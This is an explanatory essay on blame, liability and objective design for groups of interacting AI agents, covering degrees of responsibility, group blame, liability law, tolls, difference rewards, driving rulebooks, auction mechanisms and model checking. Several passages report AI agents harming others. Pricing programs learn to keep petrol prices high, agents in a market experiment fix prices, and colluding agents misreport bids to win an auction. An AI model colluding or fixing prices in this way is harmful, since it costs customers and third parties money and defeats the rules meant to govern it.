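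In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that the makers and operators of a learning machine may be unable to predict or control what it does. If people deserve blame only for what they could foresee and control, there may be nobody to blame for the machine's actions. This responsibility gap differs from the problem of many hands, in which there are too many people to choose from. Groups of agents can produce both problems at once. The petrol stations had many owners and software suppliers, and perhaps none of them expected the programs to learn that high prices are profitable.

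A common reply is that deploying something unpredictable is itself a choice. People who keep a dangerous animal can foresee that it may bite someone, even if they can't foresee whom, and the law can make them pay. This closes the responsibility gap for compensation, but it doesn't show that the owner is morally to blame for the particular bite, so Matthias's argument still has some force when applied to moral blame.

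Diffusion of responsibility concerns how people behave before a harm occurs. In 1968 the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané had students listen over an intercom to someone who seemed to be having a seizure. Among students who thought they were the only listener, 85% went for help before the seizure ended, compared with 31% of those who thought four others were listening. Shen and colleagues saw something similar among the agents in their consultancy, and companies may behave the same way. A deployer might assume the developer tested how its agents treat other agents, while the developer assumes the deployer will.

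### Degrees of responsibility

Lawyers often begin by asking whether the harm would have happened but for an agent's action. This but-for test fails when either of two agents' actions would have been enough to cause the harm. Suppose two agents run car chargers for different companies in a block of flats whose electricity supply can carry 100 kilowatts. Each agent switches on 120 kilowatts of chargers at the same moment, the main fuse blows, and food spoils in the tenants' freezers. If either agent had held back, the other would still have blown the fuse, so under the but-for test neither caused the harm.

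Under the but-for test, an agent caused a harm only if the harm would not have happened without its action. Suppose two agents share a power supply, and each switches on enough load to blow the fuse by itself. Neither counts as a cause, because the fuse would have blown without that agent's load. If each instead switches on 60 kilowatts, which is within the supply's limit alone but over it combined, both count as causes, because either could have prevented the failure. So neither agent counts as a cause in the case where each drew more power.

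Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, replace the yes-or-no answer with a degree. An agent's degree of responsibility for an outcome is

1/(k + 1),

where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that agent. An agent that isn't a cause at all gets 0.

Their main example is a vote. If a candidate wins 6 to 5, any one supporter could have reversed the result by switching sides. Nothing else has to change, so k is 0 and each supporter bears responsibility 1. If the candidate wins 11 to 0, five other supporters would have to switch before any single vote became critical, so k is 5 and each supporter bears 1/6. With the chargers at 120 kilowatts, one agent would have to hold back before the other's choice became critical, so k is 1 and each agent bears 1/2. At 60 kilowatts, each bears 1.

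The winning voters' degrees of responsibility add up to 6 in the close vote and to 11/6 in the unanimous one, rather than to 1, so a court would need a further rule to turn them into shares of the damages.

Degrees of responsibility also depend on timing. Chockler and Halpern discuss two children, Suzy and Billy, who both throw rocks at a bottle with perfect aim. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it. She bears responsibility 1/2, and Billy bears none, although his rock would have broken the bottle a moment later. If one company's chargers came on a hundredth of a second before the other's, the same reasoning would assign the second company no responsibility. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, compares this approach with the legal scholar Richard Wright's NESS test, under which an action is a cause if it was a necessary element of a set of conditions sufficient for the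 harm. When the two loads arrive together, NESS also counts both as causes, since either was sufficient, but it does not assign degrees of responsibility.

In Chockler and Halpern's account, an agent's degree of blame also depends on what it knew or should have known. They imagine a firing squad of ten in which one rifle holds live bullets and nobody knows which. The marksman with the live bullets bears responsibility 1 for the death and the others bear 0. But before firing, each had a one-in-ten chance of being the killer, so each has a degree of blame of 1/10. Neither measure depends on intentions, and Chockler and Halpern don't present them as a complete account of moral responsibility.

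### Blaming a group and dividing the blame

*Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (Friedenberg and Halpern, 2019) begins with the example of 100 fishermen who share a lake. If ten or more overfish, the fish will die out. Each fisherman expects at least ten others to overfish, so they all do, and the fish die out. Individually, the fishermen have almost no blame because none of them could have changed the result, but as a group they are clearly to blame.

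Friedenberg and Halpern therefore ask what the group could have achieved by coordinating, and at what cost:

group blame = (p₁ − p₂) × (N − c)/N.

Here p₁ is the probability of the harm as things stood, p₂ is its probability if the group had coordinated, c is the extra cost of coordinating, and N sets how much that cost counts. If the group could have coordinated in several ways, its blame is the highest figure that any of them gives. If coordination would have saved the fish for certain, at a cost of 20 when N is 100, the group's blame is 0.8. If the fishermen have no common language and the cost is close to 100, their blame is close to 0.

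Friedenberg and Halpern divide the group's blame among its members using the Shapley value, which economists developed for sharing the gains from cooperation. If members join the group one by one, each arrival may increase what the group could have prevented, and so raise its blame. A member's share is the average increase in blame they bring over every possible order of joining. H. Peyton Young proved in 1985 that only this method meets three conditions: the shares add up to the group's total, they don't depend on the members' names, and a member's share doesn't fall from one situation to another if their contribution to every possible group stays the same or rises. If the 100 fishermen are alike, each bears a hundredth of the group's blame.

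The shares of blame depend on what each member could have done. In another example, seven committee members vote on a bill that needs four votes, and it fails. One member voted no and believed that switching would cost her 2,000 units. Her blame is 0.073, but it would be 0.120 if she had put the cost at 500. A member who voted yes still gets 0.022, because that member could have put pressure on the others.

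The method works well for the chargers until communication fails. The figures below assume that holding back or coordinating would have no downside, and that each agent expected the other to switch on.

| Blame or responsibility of each agent | 120 kW each (either blows the fuse) | 60 kW each (only both together do) |
|---|---|---|
| But-for test | not a cause | a cause |
| Degree of responsibility | 1/2 | 1 |
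| Share of group blame, agents can coordinate | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Share of group blame, agents can't coordinate | 0 | 1/2 |

At 120 kilowatts, neither agent could have saved the fuse alone, so any blame depends on their ability to coordinate. If they couldn't coordinate, neither is to blame, even though each overloaded the supply by itself. That can't be the right basis for compensation. Friedenberg and Halpern do allow an assessor to use the beliefs an agent ought to have had. If an agent ought to have allowed for the other charger being idle, it could have reduced the risk by holding back, so it bears some blame. One could also blame the companies for installing chargers that can't communicate.

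Some philosophers reject the idea of dividing blame. Friedenberg and Halpern cite David Cooper, who compared a group's responsibility to the taste of a stew, because no one can measure how much of the taste comes from each ingredient. That may be true of moral blame, but a court that awards the tenants money still has to decide who pays how much.

### Who should answer?

The argument for holding developers accountable is that they know most about how an agent works and can correct a fault in every copy at once. If they had to pay for harm, they would also have a reason to test their agents alongside other companies' agents. But a developer can't test every combination, and may not know, for example, that its charging agent will share a power supply with a competitor's.

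Deployers choose where an agent works, what it may do and which other agents it interacts with. When one organisation runs the whole group, as in Xu and colleagues' supervised teams, it can add a check on every action, and it seems reasonable to expect the organisation to account to outsiders for any harm. It is less able to do so when the harm comes from a flaw inside a model it can't inspect.

Users give the instructions and receive the benefit. Someone who tells an agent to fix prices should answer for the result. It is harder to justify holding a passenger responsible for a self-driving car's share of a traffic jam, or a tenant responsible because their plugged-in car contributed to a harm. Most users can't see the other agents, let alone control them.

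A shared fund would pay victims without first settling whose agent did what. The United States compensates people for rare vaccine injuries this way, using a small tax on each dose. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider compulsory insurance for robots, backed by a fund for damage that no policy covered. It also raised the possibility of a legal status for the most advanced robots that would make the robots themselves liable. But a robot has no money unless a person provides it, so this would still require insurance. The main objection to a fund is that careful companies pay for careless ones. Charging companies with more accidents a higher contribution would help, but someone would then have to determine whose agents caused each accident.

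These positions are easier to combine than their supporters sometimes suggest. The tenants could recover their whole loss from either charging company, and the companies could then use their logs to argue over how to split it. A fund would compensate victims who can't identify any company. This arrangement puts the burden of investigation on the firms that have the records, which matters a good deal because failure attribution is still so unreliable.

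### What current law and guidance provide

Courts in many countries already use part of this arrangement. Under joint and several liability, a victim can recover the full amount from any one of the parties liable for the same harm. Friedenberg and Halpern note that whoever pays can try to recover part of the money from the others, and bears the loss if the others are bankrupt. The victim still has to show that each party is liable, which is difficult when every agent did what its maker intended.

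The European Union's new Product Liability Directive makes it easier in some cases to hold manufacturers liable. It treats software, including AI, as a product. A manufacturer is liable for harm from a defect even if it took reasonable care, and manufacturers liable for the same damage are jointly and severally liable. A third party's contribution to the damage doesn't reduce their liability. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, and it covers products that reach the market after that date. Older products remain under the 1985 rules, and courts have yet to test the new rules.

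Three other provisions are directly relevant to groups of agents. Courts judging whether a product is defective must consider the foreseeable effects of other products connected to it. A charging agent that ignores the other loads on its supply might therefore be defective even at 60 kilowatts. Courts can also order a company to disclose evidence. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, and the claimant has shown that a defect or causal link is likely, courts can presume it, and the company must then disprove it.

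But the directive covers only death, injury, damage to private property and loss of private data. It would cover the tenants' spoiled food but not hours lost in traffic or the extra money drivers paid for petrol, which are typical harms from interacting agents. It also applies mainly to manufacturers and importers, so claims against a careless deployer depend on national law. The Commission had proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make such claims easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025.

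European competition law forbids competitors to agree on prices or coordinate them, but a firm may respond independently to what its rivals charge. If pricing programs learn to keep prices high without communicating, their owners may have broken no rule, even if complete logs show what the programs did. Since 2023, Germany's cartel office has been able to order changes in a seriously disrupted market even when no firm has broken the law. Those changes could lower future prices but would not compensate past customers.

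A California law in force since January 2026 addresses the responsibility gap. Defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system can no longer argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute causation and point to other people's fault, so the problem of many hands remains.

Official guidance has begun to deal with interaction directly. The Australian government published Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, on 10 August 2026. The research organisation Gradient Institute wrote it for the Department of Industry, Science and Resources. It warns that failures can arise between agents "that no single organisation's controls can reach", and it sorts deployments by how much common governance the agents share:

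- **Singular governance:** one organisation governs all the agents and can change any of them. Shen and colleagues' simulated consultancy would belong here.
- **Federated governance:** several organisations use a shared environment under agreed rules. The two charging companies would be in this position if the building's owner set limits for both.
- **Open environments:** agents meet on public infrastructure such as the internet, with no central authority.

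For each risk, Reid and colleagues identify who is in a position to act. At each successive level, the deploying organisation has less control. This also helps in assigning accountability, because it makes little sense to hold a company to a standard it has no power to meet. But being able to prevent a harm doesn't by itself make an organisation liable for it. Reid and colleagues make no policy recommendations, and the government states that publication does not commit it to any course of action. Reid and colleagues also limit their framework to agents built on language models, so they don't claim that it covers pricing programs like those at the petrol stations.

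### Correcting agents while they run

*Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS* (Alqithami, 2025) proposes software that would trace and correct bad group behaviour as it develops, whereas lawsuits come after the harm. Designers first write down rules, such as a limit on inequality between agents. The system then keeps a tamper-evident record of actions and messages, checks for a lasting rise in violations, and estimates which agents contributed most. Finally, it intervenes, for example by changing those agents' rewards, replacing part of their decision rules or restricting their communication.

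Alqithami assigns responsibility by asking whether an event would still have occurred if only certain agents could have influenced it, and then applying the Shapley value. Both charging agents would get 1/2 whether each drew 120 kilowatts or 60, and whether or not they could communicate. This avoids the zero in Friedenberg and Halpern's method, but it treats an agent whose draw alone would overload the supply the same as one that stayed within the limit.

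Alqithami tested the system in 87,480 simulated runs with up to 100 agents, plus a smaller set with 500. In 96% of the 324 conditions, the system reduced the share of interactions that broke the rules. The median reduction was 11.9%, which would lower a 10% violation rate to about 8.8%. The agents' total welfare barely changed, and the effects on inequality were mixed. When some agents deliberately misbehaved, the system took a median of 71 steps to detect it. When a tenth of the agents misbehaved, the agent it ranked as most responsible was the right one 97% of the time.

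That last figure warrants the same caution as the results on planted errors, because Alqithami placed the misbehaving agents in the simulation. In live use, the system can't replay events to see what would have happened otherwise, so it infers influence from whether one agent's actions help predict another's. Two pricing programs that both react to crude oil prices could appear to influence each other when neither does.

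Alqithami also proves that if interventions cost more on average than an adversary gains, the long-run share of rule-breaking interactions stays below 100%, though it could still be 99%. The cost in the theorem also includes the supervisor's own computing and bandwidth, which wouldn't deter an adversary.

A more basic limit is that someone must have the authority to change every agent's rewards or decision rules, which a company has over its own fleet but not over a competitor's. Rival petrol stations have no reason to install software that would lower their margins unless a regulator requires it. Even where the system works, tracing and correction are only part of accountability, and the tenants would still need a company or a fund to pay for the food.

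## Ways to write objectives that count harm to others

Lawsuits, compensation funds and live corrections all respond to harm that has already begun. Designers can also act earlier by writing objectives that penalize an agent whenever it makes others worse off. To do this, they have to measure the harm and account for everyone who bears it.

### Tolls

On Pigou's two roads, drivers on the narrow road ignore the delay they cause. A Pigouvian toll adds that delay to each driver's own cost. In *Topology-Aware Congestion Pricing* (2026), the formula for the toll on a road is

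toll = x* · ℓ′(x*),

where x* is the road's traffic at the system optimum and ℓ′ is the rate at which its travel time rises with traffic. On the narrow road x* is ½ and ℓ′ is 60 minutes, so the toll is worth 30 minutes. The wide road never slows down, so its toll is zero.

With half the drivers on each road, the narrow road takes 30 minutes and now has a toll worth another 30 minutes, while the wide road takes 60 minutes. Nobody gains by switching. If more than half took the narrow road, its driving time plus toll would be equivalent to over 60 minutes, and some would leave. Selfish drivers therefore settle at the optimum, and average driving time falls from 60 minutes to 45.

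The drivers are no better off until somebody spends the toll revenue, because each driver's time and toll together still cost the equivalent of 60 minutes. *Demand-Independent Optimal Tolls* (2017) cites a proof that, for all linear delays, marginal-cost tolls bring no improvement if the toll counts as a cost. The whole gain is in the revenue, worth an average of 15 minutes per driver. Time spent in a queue is lost, as *Transportation Network Analysis, Volume I* (2025) points out, but toll money can go back to travellers. An equal rebate would reduce each driver's cost to the equivalent of 45 minutes.

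Drivers pay in money, however, and they value their time differently. A €10 toll deters someone who would pay €5 to save half an hour and hardly affects someone who would pay €50. Tolls can also keep people at home. *Congestion Games with Heterogeneous Valuations* (2026) gives a one-road example in which half of the agents would travel without the toll, but only the third who value the trip most travel with it. This outcome is the best one if value means willingness to pay, which depends on income as well as need.

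Tolls equal to marginal cost can also make the worst case worse when there are only a few agents. In *Optimal Taxes in Atomic Congestion Games*, Paccagnan, Chandan and colleagues (2019) found that when delays are linear and there are no tolls, total delay at the worst equilibrium can be 2.5 times the minimum possible. With marginal-cost tolls, it can be 3 times the minimum. Tolls they designed for this setting lower the ratio to about 2.01.

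Making an agent count the delay it causes others can leave the group worse off, even if it looks fair. Suppose two delivery robots use two loading bays. Each robot is 1 minute from its near bay and 3 minutes from the other, and sharing a bay delays both by 1.5 minutes. If each is heading for its far bay, their total time is 6 minutes. When the robots count only their own time, one switches to its near bay, because sharing it would take 2.5 minutes instead of 3. The other then switches to its own near bay, and the total drops to 2. But if the first robot also counts the 1.5 minutes it would add to the other's time, switching counts as 4 minutes, so it stays on course. The total remains 6 minutes unless both robots switch together. Paccagnan and colleagues note earlier work showing that marginal-cost tolls, which add this kind of delay to an agent's objective, become optimal as more agents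 join a fixed network.

### Rewards that subtract the harm

Designers of learning agents can build the charge into the reward. Wolpert and Tumer (2011), in *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox*, treat tolls as a special case of a broader method, which is to replace each agent's goal with one that serves the group. Their main tool is the difference reward:

Dᵢ = G(everyone's actions) − G(the same actions with agent i's removed),

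where G is the system-level objective. The second term doesn't depend on what agent i does, so any action that raises Dᵢ raises G by the same amount. The subtraction also removes much of the noise that the other agents create, which eases the credit assignment problem.

Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer (1999), in *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems*, tested this with 168 agents that each chose one night a week to visit a bar. A night was most valuable with six visitors and nearly worthless when crowded. When agents received an equal share of their night's value, they spread out over the week and crowded every night. In a typical run, the week's total value averaged 3.25 with these rewards, 6.01 when every agent received the total as its reward, and 13.05 with difference rewards. The agents that received the total eventually found the best arrangement, but they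 needed 6,500 weeks, more than 30 times as long as the agents with difference rewards.

The total was highest when six agents attended on each of six nights and the other 132 all attended on the seventh, which gave most of the agents a bad evening. A difference reward leads agents to pursue the system objective G, even where G is unfair.

For traffic, Psarou, Rams and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Autonomous Vehicle Routing Needs Social Awareness for Coexistence with Human Drivers*, use a version with an adjustable weight:

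rᵢ = −(own travel time) − β · (marginal cost).

The marginal cost is the total time everyone else saves when the same day is simulated without car i. The car is selfish if β is 0, and the formula equals the difference reward for total travel time if β is 1. In the two-car example, a car that joins the other on the motorway gets 3 points but takes 3 from the other car, so its reward is 0. The empty beachfront is worth 2, so one car now has a reason to go there.

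This method needs an extra simulation for every car on every day of training, which comes to four million simulations for 400 cars over 10,000 days. Theory alone doesn't settle the value of β, because in Psarou and colleagues' simulated cities a small β helped and a larger one made total travel time worse. The marginal cost counts only delay, not the danger to children at the school.

### Weights and limits

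A toll expresses every harm in one currency, which is harder to defend when the harms differ in kind. Engineers usually do it anyway. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, describes how a self-driving car typically chooses its path. The software scores each possible path for safety, comfort, progress and other aims, and picks the path with the lowest

total cost = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₙcₙ,

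where each c is a cost and each w its weight. Engineers adjust the weights in test scenarios. Nobody claims, Wang adds, that the result is a defensible judgement about how to distribute risk.

A system that minimizes a weighted sum of penalties can break a safety rule if doing so reduces its other penalties enough. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes a car that can't stop in time and must either hit an obstacle or cross a double line into an empty lane. Suppose the engineers set a penalty of 1 point per km/h of impact speed and 2 points per metre driven over the line. The penalty is 20 points for hitting the obstacle at 20 km/h and 30 points for driving 15 metres over the line, so the car hits the obstacle.

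A penalty of 5 points per km/h would correct this case, since the collision would then incur 100 points. But an impact at 5 km/h would incur only 25, so the car would still choose it over crossing the line. The same problem arises at any weight if the impact is slow enough.

Weighted sums also make an agent's choices hard to explain. Hayes and colleagues imagine asking a robot why it smashed a vase. If the robot uses a single combined score, it can report only that swerving would have scored 3.451 lower. If it kept its objectives separate, it could report that swerving would have raised the chance of bumping into the family dog by 0.5%. The owner could then reply that the estimate is wrong, or that the dog wouldn't have minded.

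Designers can instead take one harm out of the sum and limit it. On Pigou's roads, they might minimise average travel time on the condition that no more than 100 of the 1,000 cars pass the school. Average travel time then rises from 45 minutes to 54.6, and the limit holds however much time an exception would save. *Carbon Pricing in Traffic Networks* (2025) studies such limits as budgets for externalities. In this example, a toll worth 6 minutes on the narrow road would enforce the limit by sending exactly 100 cars past the school, since the narrow road takes 54 minutes with 900 cars on it.

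The limit treats 100 cars a morning as no worse than none. Lowering it to 99 would add 48 minutes to the drivers' total travel time, so whoever chose 100 decided, knowingly or not, that keeping one more car away from the school wasn't worth that time. A limit also doesn't help an agent choose what to do when it can't meet the limit, such as when a car can't avoid a collision and has to choose what to hit.

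### Priority orders

Censi and colleagues worked at nuTonomy, a developer of self-driving cars, and their rulebooks are meant for such cases. A rulebook is a set of rules with an order of priority. Each rule gives an outcome x a score r(x) for how badly it breaks the rule, such as the time spent above the speed limit or the energy of an impact on human bodies. Outcome x is at least as good as outcome y if

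for every rule r with r(x) > r(y), some higher-priority rule r′ has r′(x) < r′(y).

x may do worse on one rule only if it does better on a more important one. If the collision rule ranks above the double-line rule, the car crosses the line to avoid even the gentlest impact. Some rules can remain unranked against each other, which leaves manufacturers free to decide between them.

An experiment by Censi and colleagues shows that the order of the rules matters as much as the rules themselves. They made a car's software register two vehicles suddenly appearing 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, and moving slowly towards the car. A collision was unavoidable. With one rule against all collisions, the car swerved into the oncoming lane, because the longer path gave it more time to brake. When the researchers gave avoiding collisions that would be the car's own fault priority over avoiding those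 caused by others, the car stayed in its lane. It hit the vehicle that was driving the wrong way at a higher speed than if it had swerved, but the collision was not its fault.

The right order can also depend on the situation. *ScenicRules* (2026) gives the example of an ambulance on duty, which may drive against traffic when an ordinary car may not. Censi and colleagues used about 15 rules in their own cars, but estimated that fully covering the rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including one against scaring farm animals, arranged in a dozen priority groups.

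Strict priority has an awkward consequence, which is that the smallest gain on a top rule outweighs any loss below it. Driving always carries some risk of a collision, so a car that puts collision risk first would never leave the garage. Wongpiromsarn (2026), in *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty*, avoids this by giving each rule a threshold:

score = max(risk − threshold, 0).

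All paths below the threshold get a score of zero, so the car chooses among them using the lower-priority rules. Wongpiromsarn's method also includes other people's reactions in the risk calculation, such as a pedestrian being more likely to step out when the car slows near a crossing. The threshold solves the problem of the car in the garage, but it requires someone to state how much collision risk is acceptable.

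### Rules of conduct

All these methods evaluate results. Another approach is to specify what each agent must do, as traffic law does. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017), a paper from the driving-technology company Mobileye, proposes the best-known example for self-driving cars, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). RSS turns the legal duty to take reasonable care into formulas. It is intended to ensure that a car never causes an accident. No car can guarantee that it will never be in one, since others may hit it while it is hemmed in on all sides.

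Mobileye's *Implementing the RSS Model on NHTSA Pre-Crash Scenarios* defines a safe following distance by a worst case. The car in front brakes as hard as it can. The car behind accelerates throughout its response time, then brakes at a lower rate that it can be relied on to achieve. The distance is safe if they still don't collide:

d = vᵣρ + ½aρ² + (vᵣ + aρ)²/(2b) − v_f²/(2B).

Here vᵣ and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the response time, a is the rear car's maximum acceleration, b is its minimum braking, and B is the front car's maximum braking. The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it brakes, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the front car's braking distance.

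Suppose both cars travel at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), the response time is 1 second, a is 2 m/s², b is 4 m/s² and B is 8 m/s². Then

d = 20 + 1 + 22²/8 − 20²/16 = 20 + 1 + 60.5 − 25 = 56.5 metres.

If b is 6 instead of 4, the safe distance shrinks to about 36 metres. A lane of 4.5-metre cars could carry about 1,760 cars an hour at the shorter distance and 1,180 at the longer one, so a cautious setting delays other people. Mobileye leaves the values to industry and regulators, and has suggested that one country might choose longer gaps while another puts more weight on fitting smoothly into traffic.

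The same definitions determine which car is responsible for a collision. A situation becomes dangerous when two cars are too close both lengthwise and sideways. From that moment, each car has a prescribed response, and whichever car didn't follow it is responsible for a collision. For example, if a car keeps 60 metres behind another and fails to brake in time when the front car brakes hard, the rear car is responsible. If another car cuts in 10 metres ahead of the rear car, the car that cut in creates the danger and is responsible, provided the rear car drove properly. Mobileye still expects the rear car to brake moderately. When two cars meet head-on in one lane, both must brake, and the one in the wrong lane must brake harder.

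Clear rules avoid some of the puzzles about causation. In the earlier example of two car chargers on a 100-kilowatt supply, it was hard to say which one caused the failure if each drew 120 kilowatts. Under a rule limiting each to 50 kilowatts, both would be at fault. But a formal rule can differ from ordinary judgement. Mobileye concedes that at some junctions, under RSS only the car with right of way would be to blame, although people would also blame the one that failed to yield.

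Rules of conduct prevent only the harms their writers had in mind. Every car on Pigou's narrow road could keep a perfect distance and still be late, and 500 cars could pass the school without breaking a rule. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022) notes that the prescribed braking can also reduce comfort and use more fuel.

### Making honesty pay

Whoever sets a toll or a weight needs to know how much people lose from a delay. Often only the agents know this, and an agent may have reason to exaggerate the loss. Mechanism design is the branch of economics concerned with designing rules that make honest reporting each agent's best choice.

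The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism takes its name from three economists who developed it between 1961 and 1973. Each agent reports what every possible outcome is worth to it. The organiser chooses the outcome with the highest reported total and charges agent i

pᵢ = (best total the others could get without i) − (total the others get now).

An auction can also charge agents for the harm they cause others. Suppose three delivery agents want the same loading slot, which is worth €10, €7 and €4 to them. If they all bid honestly, the first wins and pays €7, the value that the second loses. If the second had bid €11, it would have won but paid €10 for something worth €7 to it. If the first had bid €6, it would have missed a €3 gain. Honest bidding is best whatever the others bid, because an agent's gain equals its own true value from the outcome plus the others' reported values, minus an amount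 it can't influence. A difference reward has the same form.

The guarantee covers only agents that act separately. Suppose there are two charging slots. A bus needs both and values them at €10 in total, while two cars need one slot each and each values its slot at €2. If all the agents are honest, the bus wins. If the cars' agents agree to report €10 each, the cars win and pay nothing. This is because, without one of the cars, the highest total value the others could report is €10, and the other car's slot already provides that. The slots then go to a use worth €4 instead of €10. Agents in Anthropic's market experiment fixed prices, so this kind of collusion is a realistic worry. One dishonest owner could do the same by registering two agents.

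The mechanism also measures value in money, so it favours those who can pay. It leaves out people who have no agent in the auction.

### Learning what people want

Another option is to infer the objective from people's choices. Developers often train language models by asking people which of two answers they prefer, then fitting a reward r so that

probability of preferring A to B = 1/(1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

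This works well when people broadly agree, but it can miss how strongly a minority objects. Suppose 60 residents would each save 1 minute if traffic went past the school, and 40 parents would each give up 10 minutes to prevent it. The residents would save 60 minutes in total, while the parents would give up 400. If all 100 people were asked to choose, 60% would pick the school route. The formula would then give that route a reward 0.41 higher, as if everyone mildly preferred it, and an agent that maximises the reward would send the traffic past the school every time.

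Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, propose keeping the stakeholders separate until the end. The agent tracks a list of outcomes v, each person i has a function uᵢ that gives the value of those outcomes to that person, and a welfare rule W combines them:

overall value = W(u₁(v), u₂(v), …, uₙ(v)).

W can be a sum or any of the fairness rules described earlier. The agent can also learn several policies, so people can vote on which one to use or switch later without retraining it. The main practical obstacle is the number of objectives. Vamplew and colleagues report that most such methods are efficient only with a few, typically two to four, and a city has far more stakeholders.

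Voting has its own problem, because majority preferences can form a cycle. Suppose equal numbers of drivers, residents and shopkeepers rank three traffic plans. Drivers prefer A to B to C, residents prefer B to C to A, and shopkeepers prefer C to A to B. Two of the three groups prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. An agent that always switched to the plan a majority preferred would keep switching indefinitely.

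In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no clever voting rule removes the difficulty altogether. With at least three options and two or more voters, no method of combining rankings can meet all of these conditions:

- It gives a consistent group ranking, whatever rankings people hold.
- If everyone prefers A to B, the group ranking puts A above B.
- The group's order of A and B depends only on how people rank those two.
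- No one person's ranking always prevails.

A points system avoids cyclic rankings, but removing a losing plan can change the winner. Suppose each plan gets 2 points for a first place and 1 for a second. If three people rank A above B above C, and two rank B above C above A, then B wins with 7 points to A's 6. Without C, which nobody ranked first, A beats B by three votes to two. A developer who chooses which plans to list can therefore change which one wins.

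Despite Arrow's theorem, majority rule works if everyone judges the plans on a single scale, such as how strict a speed limit should be, and prefers plans closer to their own ideal. The theorem also applies only to rankings, so a method that measures how strongly people feel can avoid it, as when the parents' 400 minutes outweigh the residents' 60. But then someone has to decide that a minute means the same to a parent as to a resident, which amounts to choosing weights.

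### Who chooses the weights?

With all of these methods, somebody still has to pick β, rank the rules, set the braking rates and list the stakeholders. A critic could say that this leaves the real problem unsolved, and that the formulas may even make it worse by making a political decision look like an engineering one. Censi and colleagues partly agree, writing that the important priorities "should not be up to engineers" and belong in regulation that follows public debate.

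Formulas can still help by narrowing the choice. In a study that Wang describes, researchers simulated hundreds of rules for allocating donated livers in the United States. They recorded total deaths, differences in access between regions and how far the organs travelled. Some rules were worse than another rule on every measure, so no weighting could justify them. The researchers left the choice among the rest to policymakers, who could see the drawbacks of each. An engineer who adjusts weights until a car drives acceptably gives the public no such set of options to debate.

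Wang also argues that some options can't be ranked by any weighting. Suppose a council can't decide between sending traffic past the school and delaying everyone by 15 minutes. If the two were exactly equal, cutting the delay to 14 minutes would make it the better choice. If the council still can't decide, the options weren't equal. A weighted sum always produces an answer, so the result doesn't show that the choice was hard. A rulebook can leave such a pair unranked, but the car has to act, and Censi and colleagues have developers complete the ranking before the car drives.

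The critic's strongest argument is about whose harm the objective counts. An omitted harm is harder to notice than a bad weight, which people can inspect, argue over, and test to see whether a different one would change the result. If nobody lists harm to the children at the school, their safety has a weight of zero, however the listed harms are weighted.

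## Ways to check what a group of agents will do

Even if designers list every harm and weight it sensibly, they don't know how a group of agents will behave. They can find out some of this in advance by analysing a model of the group or by running the agents and watching them. They can also block dangerous actions while the agents are working.

### Searching every state

In model checking, an engineer describes a system as a finite set of states and the possible moves between them, then writes a property the system should have in temporal logic, a notation for statements about what happens over time. A program searches the model for any run that breaks the property. If it finds one, it prints that run as a counterexample; otherwise, the property holds in the model. Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues (2022), in *On the Complexity of Rational Verification*, call model checking the most successful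 current approach to formal verification.

Suppose two one-way roads cross. Each road is empty, has a vehicle waiting or has a vehicle crossing, so the model has 3 × 3 = 9 states. Let wᵢ mean that a vehicle is waiting on road i, and cᵢ that a vehicle from road i is crossing. In linear temporal logic (LTL), G means "always" and F means "eventually". The symbols ¬, ∧ and → mean "not", "and" and "if … then". Two properties that a junction should have are:

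- **G ¬(c₁ ∧ c₂):** vehicles from the two roads are never in the junction together, so no collision ever occurs.
- **G(w₁ → F c₁) ∧ G(w₂ → F c₂):** every waiting vehicle eventually crosses.

If vehicles enter whenever the junction is empty, the search finds a collision within two moves. Vehicles arrive on both roads at once, both find the junction empty, and both enter. Giving road 1 priority prevents the collision, but the search then finds a loop in which new vehicles keep arriving on road 1 while a vehicle on road 2 waits forever. Having the roads take turns whenever both have a vehicle waiting prevents both the collision and the endless wait. The model must then record which road went last, which doubles its size to 18 states.

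A recording of traffic can reveal a collision, but it can't prove that a vehicle will never cross, because the vehicle might cross just after the recording ends. A search of a model can prove it by finding moves that lead back to an earlier state without the vehicle crossing, since the model can repeat those moves forever. A requirement that the vehicle "eventually" cross would still allow a wait of a year, so an engineer may prefer to require a crossing within, say, ten moves.

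### When there are too many states

If each of ten vehicles can be in 100 states, such as a particular position and speed, together they have 100¹⁰ = 10²⁰ combinations of states. A program that checked a billion combinations per second would need about 3,200 years, or 320,000 years with an eleventh vehicle. For some temporal logics, the search time rises only moderately with the size of the model, but the model grows a hundredfold with each added vehicle.

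Engineers therefore look for states they can treat as the same. If the ten vehicles are interchangeable, only the number in each state matters, which reduces the combinations to about 4.3 × 10¹³, and the same program would finish in 12 hours. This doesn't work if the vehicles run different companies' software. Describing each vehicle with 10 states instead of 100 would cut the search to ten seconds, but a model that coarse might not distinguish a near miss from a collision.

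### What a coalition can guarantee

LTL describes what happens but not who can make it happen. Alternating-time temporal logic, which Rajeev Alur, Thomas Henzinger and Orna Kupferman developed, adds an operator for this. The formula

⟨⟨C⟩⟩ φ

means that the agents in coalition C can act so that φ comes true whatever everyone else does. At the junction, ⟨⟨1, 2⟩⟩ G ¬(c₁ ∧ c₂) is true because two vehicles can always avoid each other if both try. ⟨⟨1⟩⟩ G ¬(c₁ ∧ c₂) is also true, but only because vehicle 1 can stay out of the junction forever. Vehicle 1 can't guarantee that it will get across safely, since vehicle 2 might drive into it. For the same reason, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety promises only that a car won't cause an accident.

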